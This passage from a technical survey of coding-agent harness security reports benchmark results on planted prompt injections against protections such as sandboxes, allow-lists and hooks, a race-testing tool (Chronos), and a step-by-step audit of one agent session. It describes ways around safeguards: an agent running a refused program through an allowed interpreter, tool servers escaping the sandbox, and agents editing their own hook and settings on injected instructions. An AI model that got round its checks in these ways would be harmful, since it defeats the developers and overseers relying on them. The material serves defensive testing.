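Shaw's cases were prepared requests, whereas HarnessSecurity-Bench, by Zhu and colleagues, gives working agents 23 programming tasks in projects that contain planted attacks. Each task tests one kind of protection. Where the harness allows both settings, the researchers run the task ten times with that protection on and ten times with it off. They judge the outcome from files, databases and what the attacker's server received, not from the agent's account. They separately check whether the agent did its legitimate work. The full experiment had 2,500 runs.

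Besides the automatic-approval result described earlier, it produced these figures:

| Protection | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
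| Tool-server permissions | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for injected text (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each protection was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the table can't show whether a list of forbidden commands is better than a list of allowed ones. Some averages also hide large differences between harnesses. Limits on file paths stopped every attack on Codex and gptme, an open-source agent, but made almost no difference on Claude Code and Qwen Code. The lower task score for untrusted projects came entirely from Gemini CLI, which wouldn't start in them.

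Network isolation blocked legitimate work as well as attacks because both needed the same access. In one task, the agent had to download a package whose installation also sent data to the attacker, and blocking the network prevented both the download and the data transfer.

The list of allowed commands had a gap that the invariant about paths predicts. In one run, Qwen Code's harness refused to run an unauthorised checking program that the project's documents described as necessary, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list. That run passed every task check, and every attack check also succeeded. In another run, the agent completed the task without the program.

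These results come from one underlying model, GLM-5.2, and from simulated services. Another model might follow the planted instructions less often, which would make the same protections appear to matter less.

### Making a race happen every time

Repeated runs are a poor way to test whether a fact can change between being checked and being used. If an attack on a vulnerable program succeeds with probability *q*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Attacks on the protected browser agent described earlier succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials. At that rate, a test of ten attempts would miss the vulnerability about 98% of the time.

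*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) presents Chronos, a tool that removes the need for lucky timing. Chronos makes the Linux kernel pause a program just as the program asks to use a file or other object it has already checked. A helper process with only the attacker's permissions then makes the change. Chronos lets the program continue and records which object it used.

One test involved runc, a program that starts containers, which are isolated environments for running software. An old version checked a folder and then attached files to it by name, so an attacker could swap the folder between the two steps. That interval was typically no more than 28 microseconds. The attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary attempts and in all 100 attempts with a pause.

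An attack can fail against a vulnerable program because the change came too late or the program stopped for another reason, so Chronos labels a version "fixed" only on positive evidence. For example, the program may use the original object even though the swap was complete, or refuse with the error message that the fix introduced. Otherwise, Chronos labels the result "indeterminate". In 800 trials where the attack had not taken effect in time, simpler checkers that looked only at the final effect wrongly declared the vulnerable runc version fixed, while Chronos never did.

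This makes it practical to search a program's history for the change that fixed a flaw. For another runc flaw, two methods based on ordinary attempts needed medians of 475 and 398 launches, while Chronos needed seven. Naeem and Henry also found incomplete fixes in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate, and in rpm, which installs software, although Debian had listed its rpm package as fixed.

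A "vulnerable" label shows that the flaw exists but doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because a real attacker can't pause the program. Naeem and Henry tested system software rather than agents, but a tester could apply their method to a harness by pausing it after an approval, changing a file and letting it continue.

### Auditing one session

Suppose a developer clones a repository, trusts the folder and asks an agent to fix a bug. The project declares a tool server that fetches bug reports and includes a skill with an embedded command that lists recent changes. The agent will run `npm test`, which executes the project's test script. The harness has permission rules, a hook that reviews shell commands, and a sandbox that covers only the shell. An auditor can test the invariants in the order of the table, using harmless programs that only write to a log.

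**The verdict must come before the effect.** The auditor sets the tool server and the embedded command to log when they start, then opens the project and leaves the trust dialog unanswered. Any log entry means something started before approval, a failure like those found in Claude Code in 2025. Once the dialog is accepted, the tool server starts, and the auditor notes whether the dialog named it. If the skill pre-approves its own embedded command, the auditor disables such commands or sends them through the hook.

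The auditor next tests every path with three forbidden actions: reading a password file, writing outside the project and contacting an unlisted address. Trying each one from the embedded command, the tool server and the test script makes nine attempts. The sandbox should stop the three from the test script, but the three from the tool server will probably succeed because the server runs outside the sandbox. Running the whole harness in a container with the same limits would cover all nine.

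**Exact execution.** The auditor approves `npm test`, chooses "don't ask again", edits the test script and has the agent run it again. If no new prompt appears, the approval covers the command's text but not the code it runs. That may be acceptable inside a strict sandbox, since developers change tests often, but it is harder to accept for the tool server. The auditor therefore also changes the command that starts the server, as a later update might, and restarts the session to see whether a prompt appears.

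**Unchanged facts.** For this test, the auditor uses the method from Chronos. The agent asks to delete the "build" folder. After the approval, the auditor pauses the harness, adds a file to the folder and resumes. If the new file disappears, the approval didn't depend on the folder's contents. A simple repair would be to have the harness move deleted folders to a recoverable location.

**Authority.** A planted bug report contains an instruction for the agent to close every other report. The tool server uses the developer's account, which has permission to close reports, so a check of that account's permissions will allow the closures. The task only requires reading, so the auditor replaces the credential with a read-only one.

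**Tampering.** The agent then receives instructions to edit the project's settings, the skill and the hook's script. All three are in a folder the agent can write to, so the edits will succeed without further protection. The auditor repeats the attempt from the test script, because a rule on the editing tool wouldn't cover edits made that way. Both routes are closed if the hook is moved outside the project and the other files are made read-only to the agent and any process it starts.

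Finally, the auditor checks what happens when the hook gives no verdict. In separate tests, the auditor stops the hook's program, delays its answer past the time limit, and sends it a call with a number larger than 2⁵³. The command must not run in any of these cases. A harness that gets no answer from a hook may fall back on its permission rules, and a strict rule could hide the problem by blocking the command. The auditor therefore repeats all three tests with automatic approval switched on.
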